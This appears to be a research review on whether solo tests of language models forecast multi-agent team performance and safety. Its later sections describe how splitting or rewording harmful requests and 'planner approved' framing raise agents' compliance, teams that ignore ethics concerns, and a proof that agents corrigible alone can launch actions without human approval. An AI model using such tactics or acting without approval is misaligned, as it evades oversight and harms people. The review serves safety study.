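The equation had also been fitted to other models' results on the same benchmarks as the held-out configurations. An evaluator might do nearly as well by choosing whichever architecture usually performs best on each benchmark, but Kim and colleagues did not include this rule in their comparison.

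They did test the equation on three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, in web research. It predicted that the hybrid team would do best for all three, but a centralised or decentralised team did better each time. Its forecasts of the teams' scores were off by only 6.1 points on average. The three models had the same intelligence index, so the equation gave them identical forecasts, including a solo success rate of 52%. Their actual solo rates were 45%, 36% and 34%. Relative forecasts therefore had an advantage for familiar tasks and models within the original range of capability, but not in this small test of models beyond that range.

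### Does the benefit end at 45%?

The study's best-known result is a rule of thumb that teams help when a single agent succeeds on less than about 45% of tasks and hurt when it succeeds on more. This is plausible because a strong agent leaves less to improve, while the overhead of coordination remains. If the rule held generally, testing one agent alone would be enough to decide whether to build a team.

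The threshold comes from two coefficients in the equation. Leaving its other terms aside, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236*b*,

where *b* is the single-agent baseline, measured in standard deviations above or below its average. The effect is zero at *b* = 0.040/0.236 ≈ 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%.

Both coefficients are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the first runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Replacing the estimate of 0.040 with the lower end of that interval would put the threshold 0.3 standard deviations below the average baseline, and using the upper end would put it 0.7 above. The second coefficient has a *p*-value of 0.105 when Kim and colleagues account for the 260 configurations coming from only six benchmarks, compared with 0.004 when they treat the configurations as independent. The coefficient of the baseline itself is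 positive and remained significant after this adjustment. They describe it as confirming the loss of benefit, but it only means that systems score higher on tasks where single agents score higher.

The researchers also checked the rule directly on 16 pairs of model and benchmark in software repair and command-line work, and it predicted the right direction for 15. However, each score came from only 20 tasks, and they compared the single agent with the best of the four teams. The best of four noisy scores will often beat one noisy score even when the architecture makes no difference. In the detailed results for these benchmarks, the best team won in all nine cases with a solo score below 45%, but the average of the four teams won in only six. The results above 45% support the rule better, because even the best team lost in six of eight cases.

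Even those losses may partly reflect luck. The gain from a team is its score minus the solo score, so a single agent that happens to do well has both a higher baseline and a smaller gain. Yang and Shi work out the size of this effect. Let λ be the share of the variation in solo scores that reflects real differences in capability, and let β be the true change in the gain for each additional point of capability. A line fitted to the observed gains and solo scores then tends towards a slope of

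λβ − (1 − λ).

If capability has no effect on the gain (β = 0) and a fifth of the variation is luck (λ = 0.8), the slope is −0.2, so every additional 10 points of solo score would appear to reduce the team's gain by 2 points. Evaluators can avoid this artefact by measuring capability on separate tasks.

The same problem affects the evidence that Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *TeamBench*, a benchmark in which a planner, an executor and a verifier have access to different files. Across all the tasks, the team's advantage over a single agent was 0.5 points, indistinguishable from zero. They then sorted 155 tasks into five equal groups by solo score. The team beat the single agent by 15.7 points in the group with the lowest solo scores and trailed it by 7 to 10 points in the top three groups. But they used the same solo runs to sort the tasks and to calculate the gains. A second set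 of solo runs would show how much of the pattern is real.

Yang and Shi tested the 45% rule in customer service, following a plan they had published in advance. Six models handled about 7,950 simulated conversations for an airline, a shop and a phone company. In the team version, an orchestrator spoke to the customer, a second agent operated the database and a third advised on company policy. The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed the technical checks, and tied in the other. In two of these combinations, the single agent scored clearly below 45%, so the rule predicted that the team would do better. The team scored 13 points lower than the single agent in one and 22 points lower in the other.

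This team's orchestrator could not see the definitions of the database tools, and the database agent carried out only about a quarter of the orders it received exactly as written, although the published plan had required 90%. A better-designed team might have done better. The experiment also could not settle whether gains shrink as models improve, because the confidence interval for the slope ran from −1.51 to +0.68. It does show that a team may not help even when the solo score is below 45%.

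Very weak models may not benefit from teamwork at all. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), models with 7 or 8 billion parameters consistently failed to gain from it. A low solo score can mean that the task needs more agents or that the model is too weak to coordinate.

### Can a team match its best member?

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a team of different models does at least as well as its best member. Four agents answered a question separately, discussed it for four rounds without assigned roles, and then voted. The researchers used 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. In some runs, they also told the team which member had the most expertise on the question.

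| Benchmark | Best member | Team | Team that knows the expert | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad knowledge (MMLU Pro) | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| Graduate science (GPQA Diamond) | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Very hard expert questions (HLE) | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% |

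Pappu and colleagues report that the teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of the scores in the last column, which a team would get if it always picked a correct answer when any member had one. Compared with their best single member, the teams lost only 0.5 to 2 points on four benchmarks but 10.5 points in mathematics.

Naming the expert raised the team's score by 7 to 12 points on four benchmarks and put it above its best member on all four. However, the researchers chose the expert for each question by checking which model did best on it, which a real team would not know. A team that did know could have reached the scores in the last column by copying the expert's answer, so the discussion still lost some of the benefit of knowing the expert.

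In three exercises from research on human groups, naming the expert helped less. In one, the agents ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the Moon, and only one agent had NASA's reasoning. The team's ranking error was 79% greater than the expert's when the others did not know who the expert was, and 82% greater when they did. Naming the expert made no real difference in a similar exercise about a shipwreck. In an exercise about choosing a student president, it reduced the excess error from 99% to 74%. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, which were small models even then and are now old.

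The transcripts suggest why it wasn't enough for teams to know who their expert was. In one Moon discussion, the expert explained that spacesuits already control temperature and refused to move a heating unit up the list. Another agent acknowledged the point, then proposed eighth place as a compromise. Teams whose members made more such compromises did worse relative to their expert in the Moon and student president exercises. Larger teams also did worse in all three exercises. A solo test measures what the expert knows, but these teams lost accuracy because the other agents gave that knowledge too little weight.

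### When agents need one another's information or work

In the benchmark questions, every agent could see the whole problem. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes an experiment in which each agent saw only part of the problem. Psychologists call this kind of task a hidden profile. Suppose four agents choose between two hotels. All of them know that the first is cheaper and closer, and each also knows about a different serious fault in it. The facts they all know favour the first hotel, but all the facts together clearly favour the second.

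Groups of four agents discussed decisions like this and then voted, with 400 trials for each model. When Anthropic gave all the facts to one agent, it chose correctly close to 100% of the time. For most models, the groups chose correctly in only 17% to 36% of trials. Guessing would have given 50%, so the shared facts misled them. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time.

The solo version of this task cannot rank the models, because they all score nearly full marks. It shows that they can weigh the facts once they have them, but in groups they also had to volunteer private facts and take a lone dissenter seriously. Anthropic found that group accuracy rose with the models' general intelligence. A harder test of a different kind might therefore predict the groups' results better than the solo version does.

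Anthropic compared five models by asking teams of 10 to 80 agents to create a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. The agents submitted pull requests, which are proposed changes to the shared code. With 80 agents, the Sonnet 4.6 team opened 876 pull requests and the Opus 4.6 team opened 980, but both merged few, often because the changes conflicted. The Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview teams merged most of theirs, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Sonnet 5, the most recent of the five, was the only model whose agents shared files extensively and still merged most of their changes.

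All the games were bad, whichever model the agents ran on. Their interfaces were baffling, and they did not run at a playable speed. Assigning the agents roles, or appointing one as chief executive, made little difference. Agents running on newer models coordinated their code better but did not produce a better game. An evaluator forecasting a team's results has to decide whether coordination or the quality of the game matters, because a model's progress on one may not carry over to the other.

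In a third experiment, Anthropic's agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Forty-five agents running on Mythos Preview shared a forum and chose where to search. They found 266 flaws, while agents that worked separately on assigned sections of code found 21. The coordinated agents also used about four times as many tokens, 27 million against 6.5 million. Anthropic had confined the separate agents to the core code, and roughly half of the coordinated agents' findings lay outside it. Within the core code, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw.

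The coordinated agents also had more tokens and more places to look, so the large difference in totals is weak evidence that coordination made them more efficient. But only 12 flaws were found by both methods, so a company trying to find as many flaws as possible would have a reason to use both, even though neither was clearly cheaper on the same code.

### Model and organisation both matter

The strongest evidence that organisation matters comes from a wildfire simulation. *Organizational principles enable collective intelligence in embodied AI* (Ji, Hyun and Chen, 2026) tested teams of up to 50 agents that controlled simulated firefighters, drones, helicopters and bulldozers. The teams attempted 25 missions, such as finding a fire, rescuing civilians and transporting crews. The researchers ran eight language models with four existing coordination methods and with their own, ORCH, which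 builds a management hierarchy for each mission.

ORCH uses one kind of manager for work that agents can do at the same time and another for work that must happen in order. For example, on a large mission, a senior manager might have the team find the fire and the water before any helicopters refill, while lower managers divide the map among the drones. When a human expert designed the hierarchies, ORCH teams succeeded in 53.1% of runs, compared with 6.9% to 13.5% for the existing methods. When a language model designed them and a second model criticised them, the success rate was 42.2%.

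In a statistical analysis, the model, the coordination method and the mission each had a significant effect on the final scores. There was no significant interaction between model and method, so there was no sign that the best method depended on the agents' model. Like the more successful part of Kim and colleagues' forecasts, this suggests that a developer may be able to compare architectures with one model and expect a similar order with another.

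Larger models did not reliably produce better teams. The mid-sized models Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 did best under ORCH, ahead of GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Ji and colleagues compared the teams' results with the models' size and their reputation on coding and mathematics benchmarks. The results are a reason not to choose a team's model by its size or general reputation. Ji and colleagues did not test each model alone on comparable missions, so we don't know whether such a test would have predicted the order.

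### What solo scores can forecast

Solo scores are a poor basis for forecasting the *level* of a team's performance, because the same models can produce very different results depending on how they work together. In *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026), a team of o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3 answered questions from five mathematics and physics benchmarks. The team averaged 47.3% when its members voted, 52.7% when they debated, and 66.7% when they used methods they had developed together on 15 practice problems, such as having one member check a particular step in another's argument. A forecast from solo scores alone could not be right for all three arrangements, so evaluators need results from at least one team with the intended architecture.

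Solo scores are more useful for *ranking* models, but they are unreliable. In Kim and colleagues' equation, more capable models tend to produce higher scores, and on TeamBench, Claude Opus 4.7 was the best of 13 models both alone and in a team. But *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) found almost no relation (*r* = 0.16) between eight models' general capability and how much groups of ten agents achieved when helping one another carried no penalty, although eight models were too few to rule out a moderate relation. Groups running on o3-mini achieved 50% of the possible result, while groups running on the more capable o3 achieved only 17%. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) treats collaboration as a separate ability, to be tested with the rest of the team held fixed.

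For the phone company in Yang and Shi's experiment, the model that did better alone did worse in the team. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded in 91.3% of conversations alone and GPT-5 mini in 77.3%, but replacing GPT-5 mini with Gemini in the team would have cut the success rate from 66.0% to 10.7%. The token limit was partly responsible. Yang and Shi based it on each model's solo use, and 68% of the Gemini team's conversations ran out of tokens. Solo scores can suggest which upgrades to try, but a company should test each upgrade in the team, under the limits the team will have.

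The effect of an upgrade can also depend on the upgraded model's role. Kim and colleagues tested centralised teams that combined a strong and a weak model from the same developer. The teams did better with strong workers and a weak orchestrator than with weak workers and a strong orchestrator. This was true for all three developers, although the smallest difference was 2 points.

Solo scores set neither a minimum nor a maximum for a team's score. The hidden-profile groups did far worse than one fully informed agent could. The team that developed its own ways of working solved 66.7% of its problems. On only 59.0% of them had at least one of its three members been right alone, so the team must have solved some that no member had. On one competition problem, all three first answers were wrong. One model had the right idea but miscounted, the second corrected the count, and the third checked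 the result. Extra computation does not explain the whole gain, since o3-mini scored 58.7% when it played all the roles itself with about the same total budget. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that a team will fail a problem because every member failed it alone.

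## Do safe individual models make safe teams?

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests and follow published rules of conduct, and they test the models mostly as single agents. A team of models that pass these tests may still be unsafe. In experiments in 2025 and 2026, many teams behaved worse than a single agent running on the same model, and a few behaved better.

### Why a team could be safer or less safe

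Suppose a model refuses 90% of a certain kind of harmful request, and a company builds a team of three agents with it. If every agent sees the whole request and any of them can stop the job, the team completes a harmful request only when all three accept it. If they decide independently, this happens 0.1% of the time (0.1³), so reviewers can make a team safer. But if the team can pass the job on until some agent accepts it, it completes 27% of the requests (1 − 0.9³). As with backups and votes, neither effect occurs if all three agents fail on the same requests.

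The 90% figure can become irrelevant when the task is split, because each agent sees only a piece of the work, which may look harmless without the original request. If a job has three pieces and the agents refuse 5% of them, the team completes 86% of the harmful jobs (0.95³). Attackers have already exploited this weakness, as Anderson (2026) notes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*.

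A team can also do harm that nobody asked for. Each agent may do its own part well and leave the safety of the whole to the others. Social psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility and have studied it in bystanders who fail to help in an emergency because other people are present. An agent often has good reason to stay within its assignment, since changing other agents' work on its own initiative can be dangerous too. But if every agent stays within its assignment, the finished product may go unchecked.

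### Consultants and programmers

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu et al., 2026) compares teams with single agents on 12 tasks that pit business goals against ethics. In ten of the tasks, the agents worked as a consultancy and wrote a proposal for a client. The researchers based these tasks on cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies, for example over discriminatory lending. In the teams, agents acting as managers, specialists and interns exchanged emails, and one agent wrote the final proposal. The single agent was given a list of roles and told to simulate a discussion among them before writing. In the other two tasks, a project manager and several programmers built either a news recommender or a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

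Seven language models graded the proposals from 1 to 7, using a rubric adapted from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics than the organisations. Part of this gap arose because single agents refused more often, and refusals earn nearly full marks for ethics. Without the refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. The organisations scored much higher on business value, so they gave clients more of what the clients had asked for.

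Shen and colleagues also had people rate 74 of the proposals without telling them which ones came from organisations. On a scale from 0 to 1, people gave the single agents' proposals an average of 0.72 and the organisations' 0.38. The AI graders gave the same proposals 0.85 and 0.42. Both groups rated the single agents' proposals higher, but the gap was somewhat smaller in the human ratings. Only one person rated each proposal, and the raters were not ethicists. The experiment's design may also have contributed to the gap, as the next section discusses.

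The transcripts show how the organisations came to write worse proposals. Agents with narrow assignments, such as financial projections, often carried on without considering ethics and ignored emails from colleagues who raised concerns. When an agent refused to take part, the others stopped writing to it and continued without it. Agents that recognised a problem tended to add a caveat instead of rejecting the plan. In the lending task, a single agent refused to exploit vulnerable borrowers and suggested fairer products, whereas an organisation recommended targeting low-income areas and planned documents to justify this to regulators.

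One news recommender failed in a way that looks more like a programming mistake than a decision to put profit before ethics. An agent wrote in the documentation that the system would minimise misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked articles higher the more misleading they seemed. As a result, 88% of the recommended articles were misinformation, compared with 20% for a single agent. Testing whether the model refuses harmful requests would be unlikely to reveal this failure.

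The gap varied greatly by model. The table shows how much the ethics score, which runs from 0 to 1, changed when an organisation of agents replaced a single agent.

| Model | Consultancy | News recommender | Sepsis treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | −0.483 | −0.142 | −0.154 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.045 | −0.142 | −0.007 |

With Opus 4.5, the gap almost disappeared on two kinds of task but was unchanged on the third. Shen and colleagues suspect that Anthropic gave Opus 4.5 additional safety training for work as an agent, but they could not check this. In the consultancy tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 had gaps about as large as those of Opus 4.1. GPT-4.1 had no general gap, because its single agents scored as poorly on ethics as its organisations. GPT-5-mini also had no general gap, but its agents often failed to send correctly formatted emails, so its results provide little evidence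 about the effect of cooperation.

OpenAI doesn't hold its models to Anthropic's constitution, so the researchers also graded the GPT models against OpenAI's own published specification. In most scenarios there was no clear difference between single agents and teams. Single agents did better in some, including the lending task, where they led by 1.4 points.

### Review and responsibility

Review gives a second agent a chance to notice a problem, but Shen and colleagues report that simple remedies based on review did not close the gap. The programming agents in their experiment already had to approve one another's work, and reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve. In one run, an agent that had written a balanced ranking method approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation.

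*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) tested a wider range of remedies on the same kinds of task, with five Claude models. In the basic software team, a project manager divided the work among eight programmers, who could not message one another.

In the sepsis task, for example, the agents were instructed to detect at least 95% of sepsis cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. To meet the detection goal, the program had to treat at least 27 patients, at an average cost of at least $1,445 per patient. To stay within the budget, it could treat no more than 14, and so would miss at least half the cases. The agents had to fall short of at least one goal, and the researchers judged the teams against the single agent's choice.

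With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs detected sepsis at an average rate about 59 percentage points below that of the single agents' programs, so they found at most about 41% of cases on average. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. But on another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five. So evaluators can't assume that a more capable model will have a smaller gap, or that a model with a small gap on one task will have a small gap on another.

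On the sepsis task, review did not reliably bring the teams back to the single agents' level. It made little difference whether the programmers reviewed one another, the manager reviewed everyone, or each programmer had a separate reviewer. Telling reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system did not solve the problem either. A group chat helped somewhat with Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview.

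Srinivasan and colleagues had more success when they made one programmer responsible for the safety of the finished system and let that programmer change any file. This worked for three of the five models. The only reliable remedy was to combine this safety lead with a manager who wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system before dividing the work. This combination also improved the worst runs, which matters to anyone who has to promise a minimum level of safety.

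A language model then read the transcripts and recorded what the agents did about safety. Agents in teams were less likely to run the complete program and look for harmful results. When they found some, they were more likely to ignore them, explain them away or treat them as someone else's job. Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that these behaviors account for a substantial part of the gap. A single-agent test can't measure the tendency to leave a problem to others, because a single agent has no teammates.

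### One model in thirteen architectures

The experiments so far concern teams whose users want a useful product. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) studied deliberate misuse, in which a user asks for something harmful. The harmful tasks came from three existing tests for single agents, with 100 in a web browser, 160 in programming and 44 on a desktop computer. The researchers ran the same tasks on 13 architectures, including a single agent, that differed in roles, topology and access to memory.

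In each attempt, the system refused during planning, refused later during execution, took some harmful action without finishing, or completed the harmful task. Each specialist had only some of the tools. The table gives the completion rates for GPT-4o, the main model in the study, and omits four architectures that differed only in memory.

| Architecture | Browser | Programming | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
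| Single agent | 10% | 9% | 5% |
| Orchestrator with one executor (three versions) | 3–5% | 14–25% | 2–5% |
| Orchestrator with two specialists | 38% | 26% | 5% |
| Orchestrator with three specialists | 27% | 24% | 7% |
| Orchestrator with four specialists | 31% | 18% | 9% |
| Four specialists in a chain | 16% | 43% | 16% |
| Four specialists who message one another directly | 7% | 21% | 14% |

Teams were usually less safe than the single agent, but not always. In the browser, a team with one executor completed five to seven fewer harmful tasks out of 100, a difference that could be due to chance. The refusal rates are stronger evidence that such a team can be safer. Two of the three versions refused 90% and 94% of the tasks during planning, compared with 75% for the single agent. With two or more specialists under an orchestrator, that share fell to 40–45%.

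In programming, the team with two specialists refused only 14% of the tasks during planning, while the single agent refused 84%. The specialists stopped another 36% during execution, so the extra chances to refuse helped. But the team completed 26% of the tasks and took some harmful action without completing the task in another 24%. Half of its attempts therefore led to some harmful action, compared with 13% for the single agent. Evaluators who recorded only completed tasks would have missed about half of these cases and would not have known which stage most needed a safeguard.

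No topology was safest in all three environments. Among the teams with four specialists, the one with an orchestrator was the most dangerous in the browser and the least dangerous in the other two environments. Hagag and colleagues suggest that what each agent could see decided how safe a team was. Specialists who messaged one another directly knew the full goal and could recognise it as harmful, while those in a chain received a colleague's output, which could look like an ordinary specification. This explanation fits the browser and programming results reasonably well, but the desktop results are too imprecise to test it, since the difference between 5% and 14% is only four tasks.

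Giving agents access to one another's full history had no consistent effect either. In programming, it raised the completion rate from 18% to 24% in the team with an orchestrator and lowered it from 21% to 15% in the team whose members messaged one another directly.

On harmless browser tasks, the teams of specialists under an orchestrator succeeded 95% to 98% of the time, slightly more often than the single agent. Ordinary performance tests would therefore not have revealed that these teams were the easiest to misuse, and a company that chose its architecture by these scores would have preferred them.

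The choice of model mattered at least as much as the architecture. In the browser, GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful tasks in any architecture, and Claude Sonnet 4 at most 7%. With two specialists, Qwen3-VL's completion rate rose from 9% to 40%, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's rose from 27% to 42%. In programming, GPT-5.4 completed none of the harmful tasks in any architecture. *Structural Safety Generalisation in Agentic AI Setups* also reports that the effect of splitting harmful requests between agents varied greatly among five other models.

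These results seem to conflict with those of Shen and colleagues, who sampled 90 consultancies with different structures and sizes and found that structure had little effect on ethics. But their consultancies had no orchestrator that split the request into small tool operations. Hagag and colleagues changed which agents knew the purpose of the work, and that may matter more than the shape of the communication network. They did not test teams with a dedicated safety monitor, which could have lowered the rates.

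### Moral judgements in groups

*MAEBE* (Erisken, Gothard and colleagues, 2025), an early experiment with models that are now old, tested whether groups also express different moral views from models answering alone. Six small or inexpensive models rated their agreement with 90 statements about moral dilemmas from 1 to 7, first alone and then in groups of six that discussed each statement for four rounds. Some statements concerned harming a few people to benefit many, and others concerned making personal sacrifices for strangers. Even when a model answered alone, its instructions described it as a member of a group, so that the wording would not cause a difference in ratings.

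For most models, the researchers could not show that individual answers predicted the group's answers. Discussion often pushed ratings towards the ends of the scale. When a group had one agent from each model, its answers also differed from the average of the models' separate answers.

Another model classified the short reasons that the agents gave for their ratings. It attributed agreement to peer pressure in 63% of the relevant responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku, but in only 0.2% of those from Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. Models that give similar answers when tested alone could therefore respond very differently to the same group. These percentages are only a rough measure, because an agent's stated reason may not be the real cause of its answer.

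The individual scores were also unstable. Erisken and colleagues reversed both the statements and the rating scale, which should have left the scores unchanged. For most models, the scores on harming a few to help many shifted considerably, sometimes across the neutral point. A score that depends so much on wording would be a poor basis for predicting a group's answers even if discussion had no effect. All these results are about expressed opinions, since the agents had no tools and took no actions.

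### Agents that accept correction alone but not together

A safe agent should also be corrigible, meaning that it allows human oversight and accepts being corrected or switched off. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) prove in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* that two agents can each be corrigible alone and still form a group that is not.

Their starting point is a model of one agent and one person. The agent can act immediately, switch itself off, or wait for the person to decide. It doesn't know whether the action would be good or bad. If it waits, the person will usually allow a good action and stop a bad one, which makes waiting attractive. But the person sometimes chooses wrongly. Let μ be the value that the agent expects from the action, σ its uncertainty (as a standard deviation), and β the degree to which the person's choices are erratic. If the agent's beliefs follow a normal distribution,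 it waits when

|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β).

An uncertain agent waits, while a confident one acts, or switches itself off if it expects harm. The agent is less willing to wait the more erratic it believes the person is.

In the two-agent version, both agents answer to the same person, and everyone receives the same payoff. The agents may disagree about what that payoff will be, but each knows the other's beliefs. They choose at the same time and cannot communicate. Agrawal and colleagues look for Nash equilibria, which are pairs of choices where neither agent could gain by changing only its own choice. The group is corrigible if waiting together is an equilibrium and there is no equilibrium in which an agent would rather act or switch off than wait.

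Two corrigible agents form a corrigible team if the value of their combined actions is the sum of each action's value. Any action by the second agent then adds the same amount to the value of each of the first agent's options, so the first agent still prefers to wait.

But the joint value isn't always the sum of the individual values. In the paper's main example, each agent controls one advertising campaign. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the joint value is 0.4*u*₁ + 0.6*u*₂, where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the values of the two campaigns when each runs alone. Each agent expects 0.48 from its own campaign and −0.48 from the other campaign. With σ = 1 and β = 1, the limit for waiting is 0.5. Since 0.48 is below this limit, each agent waits if the other agent is switched off.

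If the second agent launches its campaign without asking, launching the first agent's campaign too changes the total from *u*₂ to 0.4*u*₁ + 0.6*u*₂, a difference of 0.4(*u*₁ − *u*₂). The first agent expects this difference to be 0.4 × 0.96 = 0.384. Its variance is 0.4² × 2 = 0.32, which lowers the limit for waiting to 0.16. Because 0.384 is above the limit, the first agent also launches without asking. If it waited, the person could choose to run only the second agent's campaign, which the first agent expects to lose money. The same calculation for the second agent gives an expected difference of 0.576 and a limit of 0.36, so it launches without asking too. The only equilibrium is for both agents to launch without approval.

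In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues describe two countries whose AI systems respond to a cyber threat. Each system does best to wait if the other waits, and to act if the other acts. Both outcomes are equilibria, so the result depends on what each system expects of the other. A test of one system with the other switched off would find it corrigible but provide no information about those expectations.

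The proof shows that individually corrigible agents can form a team that isn't corrigible, but not how often this happens in practice. It assumes that agents have fixed beliefs and choose whatever they expect to have the highest value, which may not describe language models well. Letting agents communicate or take turns could also make the outcome better or worse. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a more positive result for a design in which any agent that a corrigible agent creates must also obey shutdown commands. The probability of a violation stays within a limit if learning and planning errors are small enough. This result covers an agent and the sub-agents it creates, but a company that combines separately built agents can't rely on it.

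### What a single-model safety score can forecast

GPT-4o completed 10% of the harmful browser tasks alone and between 3% and 38% in teams. As with ordinary performance, a team's rate could be higher or lower than the solo rate.

Comparisons between models are more promising. In Hagag and colleagues' browser tests, the models with the lowest rates alone also had low rates in teams. However, a small difference between solo scores could become a large one in teams. Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-VL differed by at most 9 points alone, but by at least 33 points in teams with two specialists.

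In Shen and colleagues' experiment, solo scores also correctly predicted the direction of an upgrade's effect. When Opus 4.5 replaced Opus 4.1, ethics scores rose for both single agents and organisations on all three kinds of task. But for the consultancy, the solo test gave almost no indication of how much the team would improve, because the single agent's score rose by only 0.07 while the organisation's rose by 0.50.

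A bad solo score probably predicts an unsafe team more reliably than a good score predicts a safe one. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics both alone and in organisations, and the Llama model completed more than a quarter of the harmful browser tasks when working alone. A company has good reason to reject such models or add safeguards without building a team first. A good average, even for a team, can hide rare failures. Opus 4.5's consultancies scored almost as well on ethics as its single agents, but some produced proposals with very low scores in two scenarios, about a car factory and an election.

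## How much of the measured gap comes from the test itself?

A team may do worse than a single agent because the two were tested differently, not because of how the agents work together. Suppose the travel company wants to know how often its AI agents book trips that break company policy. When the model is tested alone, it reads an employee's request and chooses "book" or "refuse" from a list. In the team, the planner rewrites the request as a series of steps before the executor sees it. All three agents can refuse, and each has its own limit on how many tokens it can produce. Because the agents write freely instead of choosing from a list, another model has to read their long transcripts and judge whether they broke the policy. If the team breaks it 10 percentage points more often than the single model, the company can't tell which of these changes caused the increase.

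The planner's rewriting of requests is part of the system and will continue after launch, so a forecast of the team's behaviour has to include its effect. The answer format, the judge and any token limit that applies only during testing are part of the test, and they can create a prediction gap that disappears after launch or hide one that remains.

### Five ways to deliver a request

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety*, tried to separate such changes in a team of two agents, a planner and an executor. They wrote 30 harmful requests, in categories such as financial fraud, privacy violations and sabotage. Each request had an explicit version and a reworded version that looked like routine work. The executor received the requests in five ways:

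1. It got the explicit request directly, as a user's message.
2. It got the reworded request directly.
3. The planner turned the reworded request into steps, and the executor got these as an ordinary user's message.
4. The planner turned the explicit request into steps, and the executor's instructions stated that the planner had checked and approved them.
5. The planner turned the reworded request into steps, and the executor's instructions again stated that the planner had approved them.

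Four small models took turns as the executor. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the planner for the other three, and GPT-4o-mini was the planner for Claude. The agents had no real tools, so the experiment measured only whether they would comply. The table shows how often they complied over three runs of each request.

| What the executor received | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-Chat |
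|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Explicit request | 43.3% | 17.8% | 8.9% | 35.6% |
| 2. Reworded request | 64.4% | 25.6% | 23.3% | 50.0% |
| 3. Steps from reworded request | 41.1% | 25.6% | 27.8% | 41.1% |
| 4. Approved steps from explicit request | 31.1% | 1.1% | 37.8% | 43.3% |
| 5. Approved steps from reworded request | 43.3% | 8.9% | 38.9% | 56.7% |

Liu and colleagues calculate three contrasts, which add up to the total difference between the explicit request and the full pipeline with a reworded request.

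| Contrast, in percentage points | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording (2 minus 1) | +21 | +8 | +14 | +14 |
| Planner (3 minus 2) | −23 | 0 | +4 | −9 |
| Statement of approval (5 minus 3) | +2 | −17 | +11 | +16 |
| Total (5 minus 1) | 0 | −9 | +30 | +21 |

For GPT-4o-mini, the total is zero because two large effects cancel out. Rewording made the model more likely to comply, and the planner made it less likely. Such a balance can easily change, and the total rose to about 17 points when GPT-4o-mini was also the planner.

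When Gemini received explicit requests directly, it complied with 8.9% of them, the lowest rate of the four models. In the pipelines, it complied with 37.8% of the explicit requests and 38.9% of the reworded ones. Rewording added 14 points when Gemini worked alone but 1 point when it received approved steps from a planner. How much each change added depends on the order in which the researchers made the changes, so these differences are not fixed shares of the total.

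Based on the first table, evaluators would have been wrong by 15 points on average if they had used each model's compliance with explicit requests to forecast its compliance in the full pipeline, where the requests were reworded. The largest error would have been for Gemini. Testing each model alone on the same reworded requests, which seems fairer, would not have made the forecast more accurate. The average error would still have been 15 points, though the largest would have been for GPT-4o-mini.

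Liu and colleagues attribute the planner's 23-point protective effect on GPT-4o-mini mostly to refusals. When requests were explicit, GPT-4o-mini complied with 6.3% of those the planner had refused and 78.6% of those for which the planner had written steps. But the 23-point figure comes from reworded requests, of which the planner refused only 8.9%. Refusals can therefore account for at most about 9 of the 23 points. The rest must come from the content of the planner's steps or from chance.

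The effect of approval depended heavily on one sentence in the executor's instructions. In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini complied 60% of the time when it was told in that sentence that the planner had approved the task, and 13.3% of the time when it was told to evaluate the task independently. For DeepSeek, the same change reduced compliance from 60% to 23.3%. Because changing one sentence had such a large effect, the result is weak evidence about planners and executors in general.

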